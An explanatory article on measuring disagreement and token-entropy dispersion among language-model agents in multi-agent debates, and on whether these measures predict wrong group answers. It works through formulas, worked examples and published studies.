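# Disagreement and entropy dispersion among language-model agents as predictors of group failure

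## What counts as disagreement and failure in a group of language-model agents?

Disagreement measures how much AI agents working on the same problem differ in their answers, and entropy dispersion measures how much they differ in their uncertainty as they write. A language model writes text one word piece, or token, at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own instructions (the prompt) and its own record of the text so far (the context). In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange text and produce one joint output, such as an exam answer or a piece of code. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups studied whether these differences are associated with wrong group answers, and whether they appear early enough to serve as a warning.

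People run agents in groups hoping that one agent will catch another's mistake. But a group costs more to run than a single agent and can fail in ways a single agent cannot. For example, an agent with the right answer may abandon it after reading the others' responses. A reliable warning of failure would let an operator stop the run, bring in outside evidence or pass the question to a person.

### One question through a debate

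*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later studies build on. One of its examples is a multiple-choice puzzle about a cube. Each face has a positive integer, each corner has the product of the three faces that meet there, and the corner numbers add up to 1001. The task is to find the sum of the six face numbers, and the options are (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 and (D) 31. The answer is 31. The sum of the corner numbers equals the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, those three sums are 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

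Three agents first answered alone and chose A, C and D, so a vote would have been a three-way tie. A round is one pass in which every agent produces an output, and this was a blind round, meaning that no agent had yet seen another's output. The program then pasted the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's context and asked for an updated answer. In the second round, all three agents answered D. Under the majority vote that many later studies use to close a debate, the group's output would be D.

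In another of their examples, the debate ended in a wrong answer. A concertgoer reports an audience of 48, overstating the true number by 20%, so the correct answer is 40. One agent began with 40 and the other with 38.4. In the second round the first agent switched to 38.4, and by the third both had settled on 38. Both this debate and the earlier one began with disagreement and ended in unanimity, so an observer could not have told from disagreement in the blind round alone which group would end up wrong.

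Studies number their rounds differently. Du and colleagues call the blind round, in which agents answer independently, "round 1", while *The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) and *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) count it as round 0. In those two papers, "round 1" is therefore the first round in which agents can influence each other.

### Who sees whose output

*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) compares debate with three other architectures, meaning patterns of which agent sees whose output.

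In a sequential architecture, the agents form a chain, and within a round each agent after the first reads only the previous agent's output. In the experiments, the chain runs from a planner through a solver and a critic to a "judger", whose output is the group's answer.

In a centralized architecture, several workers answer in parallel without access to each other's answers, and an orchestrator agent reads everything they produce. The orchestrator sends the workers feedback between rounds and writes the final answer after the last round.

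A hybrid architecture keeps the orchestrator but lets the workers read one another's outputs. Both the orchestrator and the other workers can then correct a worker, and the orchestrator still makes the final decision.

The names for these architectures vary. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses "decentralized" for agents that exchange text as peers, which includes debate. It also describes an "independent" architecture, in which the agents never communicate and the system only combines their outputs. This is in effect only a blind round.

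Architecture affects what an observer can measure. Three debaters answer the same question, so comparing their answers makes sense. A planner and a critic have different jobs, so it is not obvious what disagreement between them would mean, although the uncertainty in their text can still be measured. In the debates that Zhao and colleagues run, however, the agents speak in a fixed order, and each one reads what the earlier ones have written in the same round. Only the first speaker in round 1 answers without seeing another agent's answer, so differences recorded in that round may already reflect some influence of one agent on another.

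### Entropy, and two kinds of difference

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The formula multiplies each probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p log p

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. In a 90/10 choice, the likelier token contributes 0.14 bits and the other contributes 0.33, for a total of about 0.47 bits, so the choice is a little less than half as uncertain as the 50/50 one.

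Token entropy is this quantity computed over the model's probabilities for the next token, and it changes with every token the agent writes. The same formula works on votes. Vote entropy is 1.58 bits when three agents give three different answers, as in the blind round of the cube debate, and zero once all three answer D.

Disagreement and entropy dispersion are easy to confuse, but either can be high when the other is zero. Suppose three agents all answer D, two with an average token entropy of 0.1 bits and the third with 0.9. Their disagreement is zero, but their entropy dispersion is large. If they instead answer A, C and D, each with an average of 0.5 bits, disagreement is at its maximum and dispersion is zero. Dispersion is also zero when all three agents average 0.9 bits, because it measures how much entropy differs between agents, not how uncertain they are overall.

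The literature does not use "disagreement" and "uncertainty" consistently. Zhao and colleagues report that "strong agent disagreement in round 1" predicts failure for one family of models, but their feature measures a difference in uncertainty, computed from token entropies without comparing answers. Tang and colleagues use "uncertainty" for mostly disagreement, which they measure from the answers at three levels: how often an agent changes its answer, how often pairs of agents differ, and how unsettled the group's output is. Any comparison of their results has to be based on what each team computed.

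Disagreement is also easier to measure than entropy, because anyone who can read the agents' answers can compute it. Exact token entropy requires the model's full list of token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note that commercial services typically return only the text, or the probabilities of at most twenty tokens, so they used models with public weights.

### What failure means

A group fails when its final output is wrong, unless a study defines failure otherwise. Researchers check answers to mathematics questions against the known answers and run code against test cases. Tang and colleagues use the term "debate collapse" for debates whose final decision is based on erroneous reasoning, but their measurements compare wrong final answers with right ones, so the two definitions are nearly equivalent in practice.

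*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines failure more broadly, as a run that does not achieve what the task intended. The study used six expert annotators to examine seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts 14 failure modes into three categories. Specification issues lie in how the designers set up the task and the agents' roles. Task verification covers missing or inadequate checks on the result. Inter-agent misalignment occurs when an agent withholds information that another one needs, ignores what another has written, or fails to ask for clarification, which is different from disagreement. In one example, an agent that operates a phone application does not tell its supervisor what kind of username the login requires, and the supervisor does not ask. The two agents never give rival answers to a question, so counting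 differing answers would not detect the failure.

Agents can be misaligned even when they agree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies one of its forecasting cases as misalignment because pressure to align suppressed a correct minority view. Conversely, the agents in the cube debate disagreed completely at first, although their coordination had not failed. This distinction affects how to read Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the groups they studied fail mainly through "inter-agent misalignment". They cite Cemri and colleagues for the term, but their evidence is variation in entropy, whereas the MAST annotators worked from what the agents did and wrote. The entropy finding may well be sound, but it does not show that agents withheld information or ignored one another.

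One reason to predict wrong answers rather than faults is that faults are so common. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of faults specifically for debates, with labels such as premature consensus (agents settle on an answer before checking it). They found at least one fault in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended correctly, so a predictor of faults in general would flag almost every debate. Defining failure by outcome also has a drawback, because a group that reaches the right answer by luck counts as a success.

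### Four tests for an early warning

A measure that correlates with group failure is useful as a warning only if it is available before the group finishes, separates failures from successes, adds information beyond one agent's own confidence, and still works on new questions and models.

Some measures of disagreement are available too late to predict failure. Tang and colleagues average the disagreement between pairs of agents over every round, including the last, so their full score can be computed only after the debate ends. The part from the blind round would be available in time. In their alarm experiment, Pitre and colleagues try to predict the onset of a particular fault and count a warning only if it fires before that onset.

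Precision and recall are two of the three standard measures of how well an alarm separates failures from successes. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures that the alarm catches. If a group fails on 20 of 100 questions and an alarm fires on 30, including 15 of the failures, precision is 50% (15 of 30) and recall is 75% (15 of 20). An alarm that fires on every question has 100% recall but is useless because it doesn't distinguish failures from successes.

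Precision also depends on how common failure is. If an alarm catches 80% of failures and also fires on 10% of successes, 89% of its alarms are right when half of all questions end in failure, but only 30% are right when one in twenty does. Balancing the data between right and wrong outcomes, as Pitre and colleagues did, can therefore make an alarm look more precise than it would be for a group that is usually right.

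AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 0.83.

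A single metric can mislead. Pitre and colleagues tested a simple alarm for premature consensus that fires whenever the agents give more than one answer. Its recall was 97%, but its precision was 45% in a sample where 44% of the debates had the fault, and its AUROC, computed round by round, was 0.56.

The comparison with a single agent's confidence concerns computation as much as accuracy. A debate of three agents over two rounds takes six model calls. If the token entropy of one agent working alone already flags the same questions, the other five calls add nothing to the warning, even if they improve the answer. Confidence that an agent states in words is a weaker baseline, since Du and colleagues found that agents reported high confidence even on questions where copies of the same model gave different answers. The most important comparison is therefore with the single agent's token entropy.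 Zhao and colleagues make this comparison possible by training their predictor of correctness both with and without measurements from the model working alone.

An alarm that works on new questions may not work on new models. When Pitre and colleagues test their alarm on a question, they leave both of that question's debates out of the training data so that the alarm can't memorise it, but the training and test data still share the same models and benchmarks. Even the scale of a measure can change from one model to another. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the total entropy of a single model's response mostly ran from 0 to 100 for the LLaMA models and from 100 to 1,000 for the Qwen3 models. An alarm set to go off above 100 would flag nearly every response from the Qwen3 models, even though they were more accurate.

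## How are disagreement and entropy dispersion measured from round to round?

Researchers calculate disagreement and entropy dispersion from the agents' final answers, from the probabilities behind each token the agents write, or from the probability each agent gives to every possible answer. One example can illustrate most of the formulas. Five agents work on an arithmetic problem. In the blind round they answer 12, 12, 15, 15 and 18. After reading one another's work they answer 12, 12, 12, 15 and 12. The third and fifth agents have switched to 12, which is now the majority answer.

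### Counting answers

Pairwise disagreement is the share of agent pairs whose answers differ. Tang and colleagues write it for round t as

C(t) = 2 / [N(N − 1)] × Σ 1[aᵢ(t) ≠ aⱼ(t)]

N is the number of agents, aᵢ(t) is agent i's answer in round t, and the sum runs over all pairs of agents. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Five agents form ten pairs. In the blind round, two pairs agree, one on 12 and one on 15, so C is 0.8. In the second round, the four agents that answer 12 form six agreeing pairs, so C falls to 0.4.

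Vote entropy falls from 1.52 bits in the blind round, where votes split 40%, 40% and 20%, to 0.72 bits in the second round, where they split 80% and 20%.

The vote margin is the number of votes for the winning answer minus the number against it. In the second round it is 4 − 1 = 3. In the blind round, 12 and 15 tie with two votes for and three against each, so the margin is −1. A negative margin means that even the most popular answer lacks a majority. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) uses a similar measure for panels of five agents that decide whether to keep or remove online posts. It takes the share of agents behind the most common decision and counts a panel as agreeing when that share reaches 0.80, or four agents of five. By that threshold, the example group disagrees in the blind round and agrees in the second.

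None of these formulas uses the correct answer, so they give the same values whether that answer is 15 or 12. If it is 15, two agents were right at first and only one is right after the discussion, so the group has settled but is still wrong. If it is 12, the discussion worked.

The measures usually move together, but they can rank two votes differently. A 3–1–1 split has higher pairwise disagreement than a 3–2 split (0.7 against 0.6) and higher vote entropy (1.37 bits against 0.97), because its answers are more scattered. Yet the 3–2 vote is closer, with a margin of 1 rather than 2, and a single agent switching sides would reverse it. Entropy might therefore be the better measure of how confused the agents are, while the gap between the top two answers better shows how easily the output could change.

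Group size also affects both measures. With one dissenter, pairwise disagreement is 0.67 among three agents, 0.4 among five and 0.2 among ten. The highest possible vote entropy rises with group size, from 1.58 bits for three agents to 2.32 for five. A threshold chosen for three agents therefore has no obvious meaning for ten.

### The three scores of Tang and colleagues

Vote counts do not record who holds which answer. If two agents swapped answers between rounds, pairwise disagreement and vote entropy would stay the same even though both had changed their minds. Tang and colleagues therefore follow each agent over time. The blind round is t = 0, and the last round, T, is 1 in the example.

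Their within-agent score has two parts. The belief revision rate, M, is the share of agents whose last answer differs from their first, which is 2/5 = 0.4 in the example. The flip rate, F, counts changes from one round to the next:

F = 1 / [N(T − 1)] × Σᵢ Σₜ 1[aᵢ(t) ≠ aᵢ(t + 1)], for t = 1 to T − 1

An agent that moves from 12 to 15 and back to 12 has flipped twice, with no net change in its answer. The score is a weighted average of the two parts, λF + (1 − λ)M, with λ between 0 and 1.

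The flip rate, as printed, omits the change from an agent's blind answer to its first answer after reading the others, because the sum starts at t = 1. This omission matters for early warning. The experiments use T = 5, so each agent has five chances to change its answer, but the formula counts only four. The belief revision rate includes the missing change only if it lasts to the end. In the two-round example, the flip rate is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

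Tang and colleagues also train agents with a reward that penalises flips, whose sum does start at t = 0. But the divisor is still N(T − 1), so the "rate" can reach 1.25 when every agent changes its answer every time. Starting at t = 0 and dividing by NT would fix both problems. With that correction, two of the five agents in the example count as flipping, so F and the within-agent score are both 0.4, whatever the weight.

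The between-agent score is the average of pairwise disagreement over all rounds, which in the example is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. A group whose disagreement rose from 0.4 to 0.8 would also score 0.6, even though its agents were diverging rather than converging. The separate values C(0), C(1) and so on are therefore more informative about the course of a debate than their average.

The system-level score concerns the group's output. It is the plain average of three components, all taken from the final round:

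U = (H̃ + D + L) / 3

H̃ is the normalised entropy, which is vote entropy divided by log K so that it falls between 0 and 1. K is the number of distinct candidate answers. D is final disagreement, which is 1 if any agent dissents and 0 if the group is unanimous. L is leave-one-out instability, the share of agents whose removal would change the majority answer.

In the second round of the example, two answers remain, so K is 2 and H̃ is 0.72. One agent dissents, so D is 1. Removing any single agent still leaves 12 in the lead, so L is 0. The score is (0.72 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.57. If the group had stopped after the blind round, H̃ would be 0.96 and D would still be 1. If ties go to the smaller number, the output would be 12, and removing either agent that voted for 12 would change it to 15, so L would be 0.4. The score would then be (0.96 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.79.

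This calculation depends on several choices. If K also included 18, which one agent proposed earlier, H̃ would drop from 0.72 to 0.46 with no change in the votes. In their main text, Tang and colleagues describe the entropy as covering all rounds, but their appendix defines it on the final round only. Pooling the ten answers from both rounds of the example would give 0.82. The paper also gives no rule for ties. In a 3–2 vote, removing one of the three majority agents leaves a 2–2 tie, so L is either 0 or 0.6 depending on how the tie is broken.

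D has the largest effect. The main text allows it any value from 0 to 1, but the appendix allows only 0 or 1. Under the appendix's definition, a unanimous group of five scores 0, and the same group with one dissenter scores 0.57 if K counts only the answers still in play, with no possible score in between. The average score over many questions therefore depends heavily on how many debates ended without unanimity. This matters when comparing failed debates with successful ones.

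All the measures so far need answers that software can compare. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "0.5" and "1/2", so Zhao and colleagues use a tool that checks mathematical equivalence. Code is harder to compare because two correct programs rarely match line for line. Zhao and colleagues left debate out of their code-generation experiments for the related reason that majority voting generally does not work on programs. Researchers could run the programs and compare their outputs, but the measured disagreement would then depend on which test inputs they chose.

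### Entropy from token probabilities

Token entropy avoids the need for comparable answers, but it requires full token probabilities, which Zhao and colleagues record for every agent and round. They then summarise the token entropies in each agent's text. With Hₜ for the entropy at token t and n for the number of tokens, an agent's total and mean entropy are

total = Σ Hₜ  and  mean = total / n

Suppose the five agents have mean entropies of 0.30, 0.28, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.42 bits per token in the blind round, and 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.45 and 0.12 in the second round. In the second round, the fourth agent, which still answers 15, generates its tokens with much less certainty than the rest.

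Dispersion across agents starts from the average of these values, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which averages the squared distances from μ:

σ² = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − μ)²

Here hᵢ is agent i's mean entropy. The coefficient of variation is σ/μ, the standard deviation divided by the average, and the stability index is 1 − σ/μ. Zhao and colleagues also use features called "spread" without defining them. The term probably means the highest value minus the lowest.

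| Mean token entropies | Average μ | Spread | Standard deviation σ | σ/μ | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.054 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Second round | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.135 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| If all five stood at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between the two rounds, average entropy and pairwise disagreement both fall by about half. Dispersion more than doubles, because all five agents were fairly unsure in the blind round, while in the second round four have settled and one has not. If all five had an entropy of 0.45, the group would be far more uncertain, yet dispersion would be zero and the stability index would be at its maximum.

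The dispersion figures also do not show which agent is the outlier. If 15 is correct, only the agent that raises the dispersion in the second round has the right answer.

The stability index falls as dispersion rises, so its association with success should have the opposite sign to that of the variance. The index can also be negative. With five agents, it can fall to −1, when one agent has all the entropy and the others have none. Its value also depends on whether the variance is calculated by dividing by N or by N − 1, as many statistics programs do. Dividing by N − 1 would lower the second-round index from 0.25 to 0.16. Zhao and colleagues do not state which version they use. The choice makes little difference within one study with a fixed number of agents, but it could shift a threshold applied to another study.

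The choice of summary statistic matters most when one agent's entropy is far from the others'. In the second round the median entropy is 0.12, the average is 0.18 and the maximum is 0.45. Zhao and colleagues keep all three, along with quartiles and other statistics, which gives more than 200 entropy features. Many are near-duplicates, such as a variance and the matching standard deviation. A principal component analysis, which looks for a smaller set of combined variables, needed 43 combined variables to reproduce 95% of the variation in their 245 features. So the features hold much less information than 245 independent measures would, but still a good deal more than one or two would.

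Studies also measure how entropy changes over time. The simplest measure subtracts the group's total entropy in the first round from its total in the last. Others take the ratio of the two totals, or the standard deviation of the round totals. Some summaries cover a whole run at once, and these can mix differences between agents with differences between rounds. For example, if all five agents had a mean entropy of 0.45 in one round and 0.15 in the next, they would not differ from one another in either round, but the standard deviation over all ten values would still be 0.15.

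### Length, scale and wording

Total entropy grows with the length of the text because each token adds zero or more bits. An agent that averages 0.12 bits per token accumulates 36 bits over 300 tokens and 72 over 600, without becoming any less certain. Agents with different entropy per token can also have the same total. In the example, the first agent would reach 90 bits by writing 900 tokens at 0.10 bits each, and the less certain fourth agent would reach that total in 200 tokens at 0.45.

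A dispersion measure based on total entropy may therefore reflect who wrote more. Totals may still help predict failure, because length can itself be a sign of trouble, but a successful prediction might then reflect differences in length rather than in uncertainty. Using mean entropy removes the direct effect of length but not every indirect one, since a long text may contain a higher proportion of routine passages, which lowers the mean.

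Entropy also depends on temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities when raised and so increases their entropy. Zhao and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Mean entropy in the debates rose from 0.034 at the lowest temperature to 0.079 at the highest, while the average accuracy of the multi-agent groups stayed between 73.5% and 74.0%. A fixed alarm threshold would therefore transfer poorly from one temperature to another, as it does from one model to another.

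Ratios are less sensitive to the overall scale of the entropies. If every agent's entropy doubled, the standard deviation would double and the variance would quadruple, but the coefficient of variation and the stability index would not change. Nor would they change if entropy were measured in nats instead of bits. But a higher temperature may not raise every agent's entropy by the same factor, so these ratios can still change with temperature.

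Entropy is harder to compare across different models, because they split text into tokens differently and have vocabularies of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues build every agent in a group from the same model, which removes this source of dispersion. Tang and colleagues combine models from five different families in their main experiments. Counting differing answers works just as well in such a mixed group, but the group's entropy dispersion would partly reflect which models were in it.

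Different jobs can also create dispersion among agents that run the same model. In the sequential architecture of Zhao and colleagues, the planner writes a numbered plan, while the judger is instructed to output only the final answer. In the centralized architecture, one worker writes a mathematical solution and another writes a Python function. These texts differ in length and in how predictable their words are, so some dispersion would appear even if all the agents were equally sure of the same answer. The cleanest comparison is between debaters with the same task.

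Even there, token entropy reflects more than uncertainty about the answer. A 50/50 choice between "so" and "therefore" adds one bit but doesn't affect the solution. Zhao and colleagues separately measure entropy over only the tokens in the final answer, which excludes most of the noise from wording but also most of the reasoning. An agent whose reasoning led to a wrong answer may still write the final number with near-certainty.

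Finally, a partial list of probabilities cannot safely replace the full one. Suppose the twenty most likely tokens hold 90% of the probability and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 others. Those 1,000 tokens contribute about 1.3 bits of entropy, all of which a calculation from the top twenty would miss. The error is largest where the model is least certain, which is where accuracy matters most for an alarm. Truncated values may still be useful for ranking texts. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Buffa and Del Corro that predicted the accuracy of single models from top-twenty probabilities.

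### Fluctuation within a text and spread between agents

Token entropy varies as an agent writes. It may be close to zero while the agent copies a number from the question and jump where the agent chooses a method. The standard deviation of token entropy within one agent's text measures this fluctuation, and the standard deviation of the agents' average entropies measures the spread between agents. Either can be zero while the other is large.

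If every token in the second round had an entropy equal to its agent's average, so that each of the fourth agent's tokens was at exactly 0.45, the fluctuation within each text would be zero, but the spread between the five agents would still be 0.135. If all five agents instead alternated between tokens with entropies of 0 and 0.36, each would have an average of 0.18 and a fluctuation of 0.18, but the spread between agents would be zero.

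Zhao and colleagues reflect this difference in their feature names. They give explicit formulas for the first and third features below, and the formulas for the other two follow from the naming pattern.

| Feature in a given round | Calculation | Kind of variation |
|---|---|---|
| `mean_agent_std_entropy` | Standard deviation of token entropy in each text, averaged over the agents | Within a text |
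| `max_agent_std_entropy` | The same standard deviation, for the agent with the most uneven text | Within a text |
| `variance_agent_total_entropy` | Variance of the agents' total entropies | Between agents |
| `std_agent_mean_entropy` | Standard deviation of the agents' mean entropies | Between agents |

The paper's discussion does not always follow its own naming pattern. It groups `max_agent_std_entropy` and the upper quartile of the agents' individual entropy variances with measures of "inter-agent dispersion", but under that pattern both describe how much entropy varies within particular texts. One could calculate either for an agent working alone.

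If uneven entropy within texts predicts group failure, the warning may come from one struggling agent, and a single-agent run might have provided it with less compute. If the spread between agents predicts failure, the case that running a group provides new information is better. The two measures are likely to be correlated in real data. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so a text with high average entropy has more room for large swings, and an agent like the fourth one would tend to raise both measures. A finding about one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a study has to test both together to separate their effects.

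### Splitting total uncertainty

The remaining approach assigns each agent a probability for every possible answer instead of a single vote. A researcher can estimate these probabilities by running the same agent many times and counting its answers. For a multiple-choice question, the model's probabilities for the option letters can serve instead. Wawer and Chudziak give the standard formula for dividing up the uncertainty of such a group:

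H[p̄] = (1/N) Σ H[pᵢ] + I

Here pᵢ is agent i's distribution over the answers, and p̄ is the average of those distributions. The left side is the entropy of p̄, which is the group's total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average of the agents' own entropies. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the agent's identity, which measures how much knowing the agent helps to predict the answer. It is zero when all the agents have the same distribution, and it grows as their distributions move apart.

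Suppose that in the second round four of five agents give the answer 12 a probability of 0.9 and 15 a probability of 0.1, while the remaining agent gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The average distribution is 0.76 for 12 and 0.24 for 15, with an entropy of 0.80 bits. The agents' own entropies average 0.52 bits, and the remaining 0.28 bits measure disagreement. About a third of the group's uncertainty comes from differences between agents and the rest from each agent's own uncertainty.

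If every agent were completely certain of its answer, the average of their own entropies would be zero and the mutual information would equal the vote entropy, 0.72 bits. Vote entropy is therefore the special case of mutual information in which each agent puts all its probability on the answer it votes for. If all five agents instead shared one distribution, 80% for 12 and 20% for 15, the total entropy would again be 0.72 bits, but none of it would be disagreement. Five such agents, each answering once, would split 4–1 in favour of 12 about 41% of the time.

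One vote from each agent is therefore not enough to tell whether the agents differ or whether identical agents happened to draw different answers. In the blind round, copies of one model with the same prompt draw from the same distribution, so all of their disagreement comes from random sampling. That disagreement may still be a useful signal, because a split vote suggests that the shared distribution is uncertain, but repeated samples from one agent would provide the same information.

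Mutual information also differs from entropy dispersion. Suppose one agent gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.9 and the answer 15 a probability of 0.1, and another agent does the reverse. Their entropies are equal, so the dispersion is zero. But the mutual information is 0.53 bits, more than half the maximum, because the agents are equally confident in different answers.

In the standard interpretation, the average of the agents' own entropies measures "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the task. The mutual-information term measures "epistemic" uncertainty, which better models or more knowledge could remove. Wawer and Chudziak object that agents may also disagree because they lack context, react to small differences in their prompts, vary at random or weigh competing values differently. In their panels, the five agents come from one model, and their prompts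 direct them to different concerns, such as harm to users or free expression. Much of their disagreement may reflect those instructions, and a better model would not necessarily remove it. The formula contains only output probabilities, so all these causes can produce the same value.

Their alternative uses the agents' written justifications. A separate model converts each justification into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The researchers then average the similarity over all ten pairs of agents, as pairwise disagreement does for answers. In the arithmetic example, the fourth agent might follow the same steps as the others and make an error at the end, or it might interpret the question differently from the start. Pairwise disagreement is 0.4 in both cases, but the justifications would probably be more similar in the first.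 Wawer and Chudziak claim only to measure similarity between texts, because an agent's written justification may not reflect how it reached its answer.

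## Why would disagreement indicate error at all?

If a question has only one right answer and two agents answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer. The group's output may still be right. Whether a split vote makes a wrong output more likely depends on how the agents' mistakes overlap, and with some kinds of overlap, a split vote is less likely to give a wrong output than a unanimous one.

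### A floor under error

Suppose two agents have error rates p₁ and p₂ over a set of questions and disagree on a share d of them. Every disagreement includes at least one error, so

d ≤ p₁ + p₂

Two agents that disagree on 30% of questions must therefore have an average error rate of at least 15%. Averaging over all pairs shows that a larger group's mean error rate is also at least half its mean pairwise disagreement. In the arithmetic example, where five agents first answered 12, 12, 15, 15 and 18, pairwise disagreement was 80%, so at least 40% of the answers were wrong. Counting votes gives a higher minimum in this case. No answer had more than two votes, so at most two agents were right and at least 60% of the answers were wrong.

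The rule fails when a question has several acceptable answers, as with code and some content-moderation decisions.

Disagreement sets no useful ceiling on error. For yes/no questions, the exact relation is

average error = d/2 + share of questions that both agents get wrong

A question on which the two agents disagree adds one error to their combined total, and a question that both get wrong adds two. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) gives the same split for any set of voters and credits it to Lacasse and colleagues. An observer who sees only the answers can measure the disagreement rate d but not how often both agents are wrong, because they agree both when they make the same mistake and when they are both correct.

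Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for that hidden term. They consider two models that judge whether claims are true. The share of false claims that both models accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the models tend to be wrong about the same claims. Suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims and they disagree on 14%. If the weaker model instead makes every mistake the stronger one makes, both accept 5% and they disagree on 5%. Shared error is then ten times as high and disagreement is almost two-thirds lower, although each model's error rate is the same.

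Contradictions can reveal some of this shared error. If a model labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" as true, one of those labels must be wrong. If two models both do this, they share an error because they have labeled the same false claim as true. But a model that labels only the false claim as true is consistent, so its mistake can't be detected from its labels alone. Gorbett and colleagues prove that counting the cases where both models contradict themselves gives the highest lower bound on shared error that can be guaranteed from the models' labels without the correct answers.

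### When disagreement equals error

In some settings, the disagreement rate is close to the error rate, which makes it a better basis for an alarm than a floor at half the disagreement rate would be. For *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained many image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When the classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, their average error was 33.7% and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When they also differed in their training data, average error was 33.6% and disagreement was 34.8%. With error rates like these, disagreement could have been anywhere from zero to about 67% and still been consistent with the floor.

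Earlier experiments showed that disagreement between classifiers exceeds error on many images and falls short of it on many others, and that these differences roughly cancel out. This contradicts one possible explanation for the link between disagreement and error, which is that classifiers always get easy images right and guess at random on hard ones. With ten categories, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time and two random guesses differ 90% of the time, so disagreement would equal error on every image.

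Jiang and colleagues explain the balance with calibration. If we train a very large number of classifiers, we can treat the share that choose an answer as the group's confidence in it. The group is calibrated if answers with confidence q are right a fraction q of the time. The researchers prove that, in a calibrated group, the expected disagreement between two randomly chosen members equals the expected error of one member.

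The proof is short for yes/no questions. Across all questions on which 80% of the members answer yes, two random members disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Because the group is calibrated, yes is right on 80% of these questions. A random member errs with probability 0.2 on those and 0.8 on the other 20%, so the error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The same calculation works for any share of yes answers, so the disagreement and error rates are equal over all questions together.

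The proof also covers a single model that samples its answers from a calibrated distribution, which is the situation of identical agents in a blind round.

The equality holds only on average. On any one question in the example, the members' error rate is either 20% or 80%, not 32%. Calibration also implies that a closer vote in a large group means a higher risk of error, which is more useful for an alarm than the equality. In a large calibrated group, the majority answer is wrong on 20% of the questions with an 80–20 split and on 40% of those with a 60–40 split.

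Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Disagreement depends only on the group's own answers, so it measures how often the group would be wrong if its confidence were accurate. In one of their examples, the right answer is A in 70% of cases and B in the rest, but a model chooses A only 20% of the time. Two samples from this model disagree 32% of the time, while its error rate is 62%. Checking for miscalibration requires the correct answers, which are enough to calculate the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the critique.

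Kirsch and Gal used 25 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 to test the alternative assumption that a group calibrated on old questions remains calibrated on new ones. Calibration deteriorated as disagreement rose and was worse still on a test set that included images from another source, so it was least reliable in the cases where an alarm would most depend on it.

Yet error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, reports a similar result. Of the two unfamiliar datasets, agreement ranked models' performance more accurately on the one with much worse calibration, with a rank correlation of 0.979 against 0.926 on the other.

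The objection therefore undermines disagreement as an estimate of the error rate more than as a warning. For disagreement to serve as a warning, failure only has to be more likely when disagreement is higher. Image classifiers seem to meet this weaker condition even when poorly calibrated, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

### How shared mistakes reverse the signal

Suppose five agents answer yes/no questions by majority vote, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right on 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of questions and all five wrong on 0.2⁵ = 0.03%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 99.9% of the time. A 4–1 majority is right 98.5% of the time and a 3–2 majority 80%, so split votes overall give the right answer 91.4% of the time. Almost every failure follows a split vote, so disagreement is a good warning of error.

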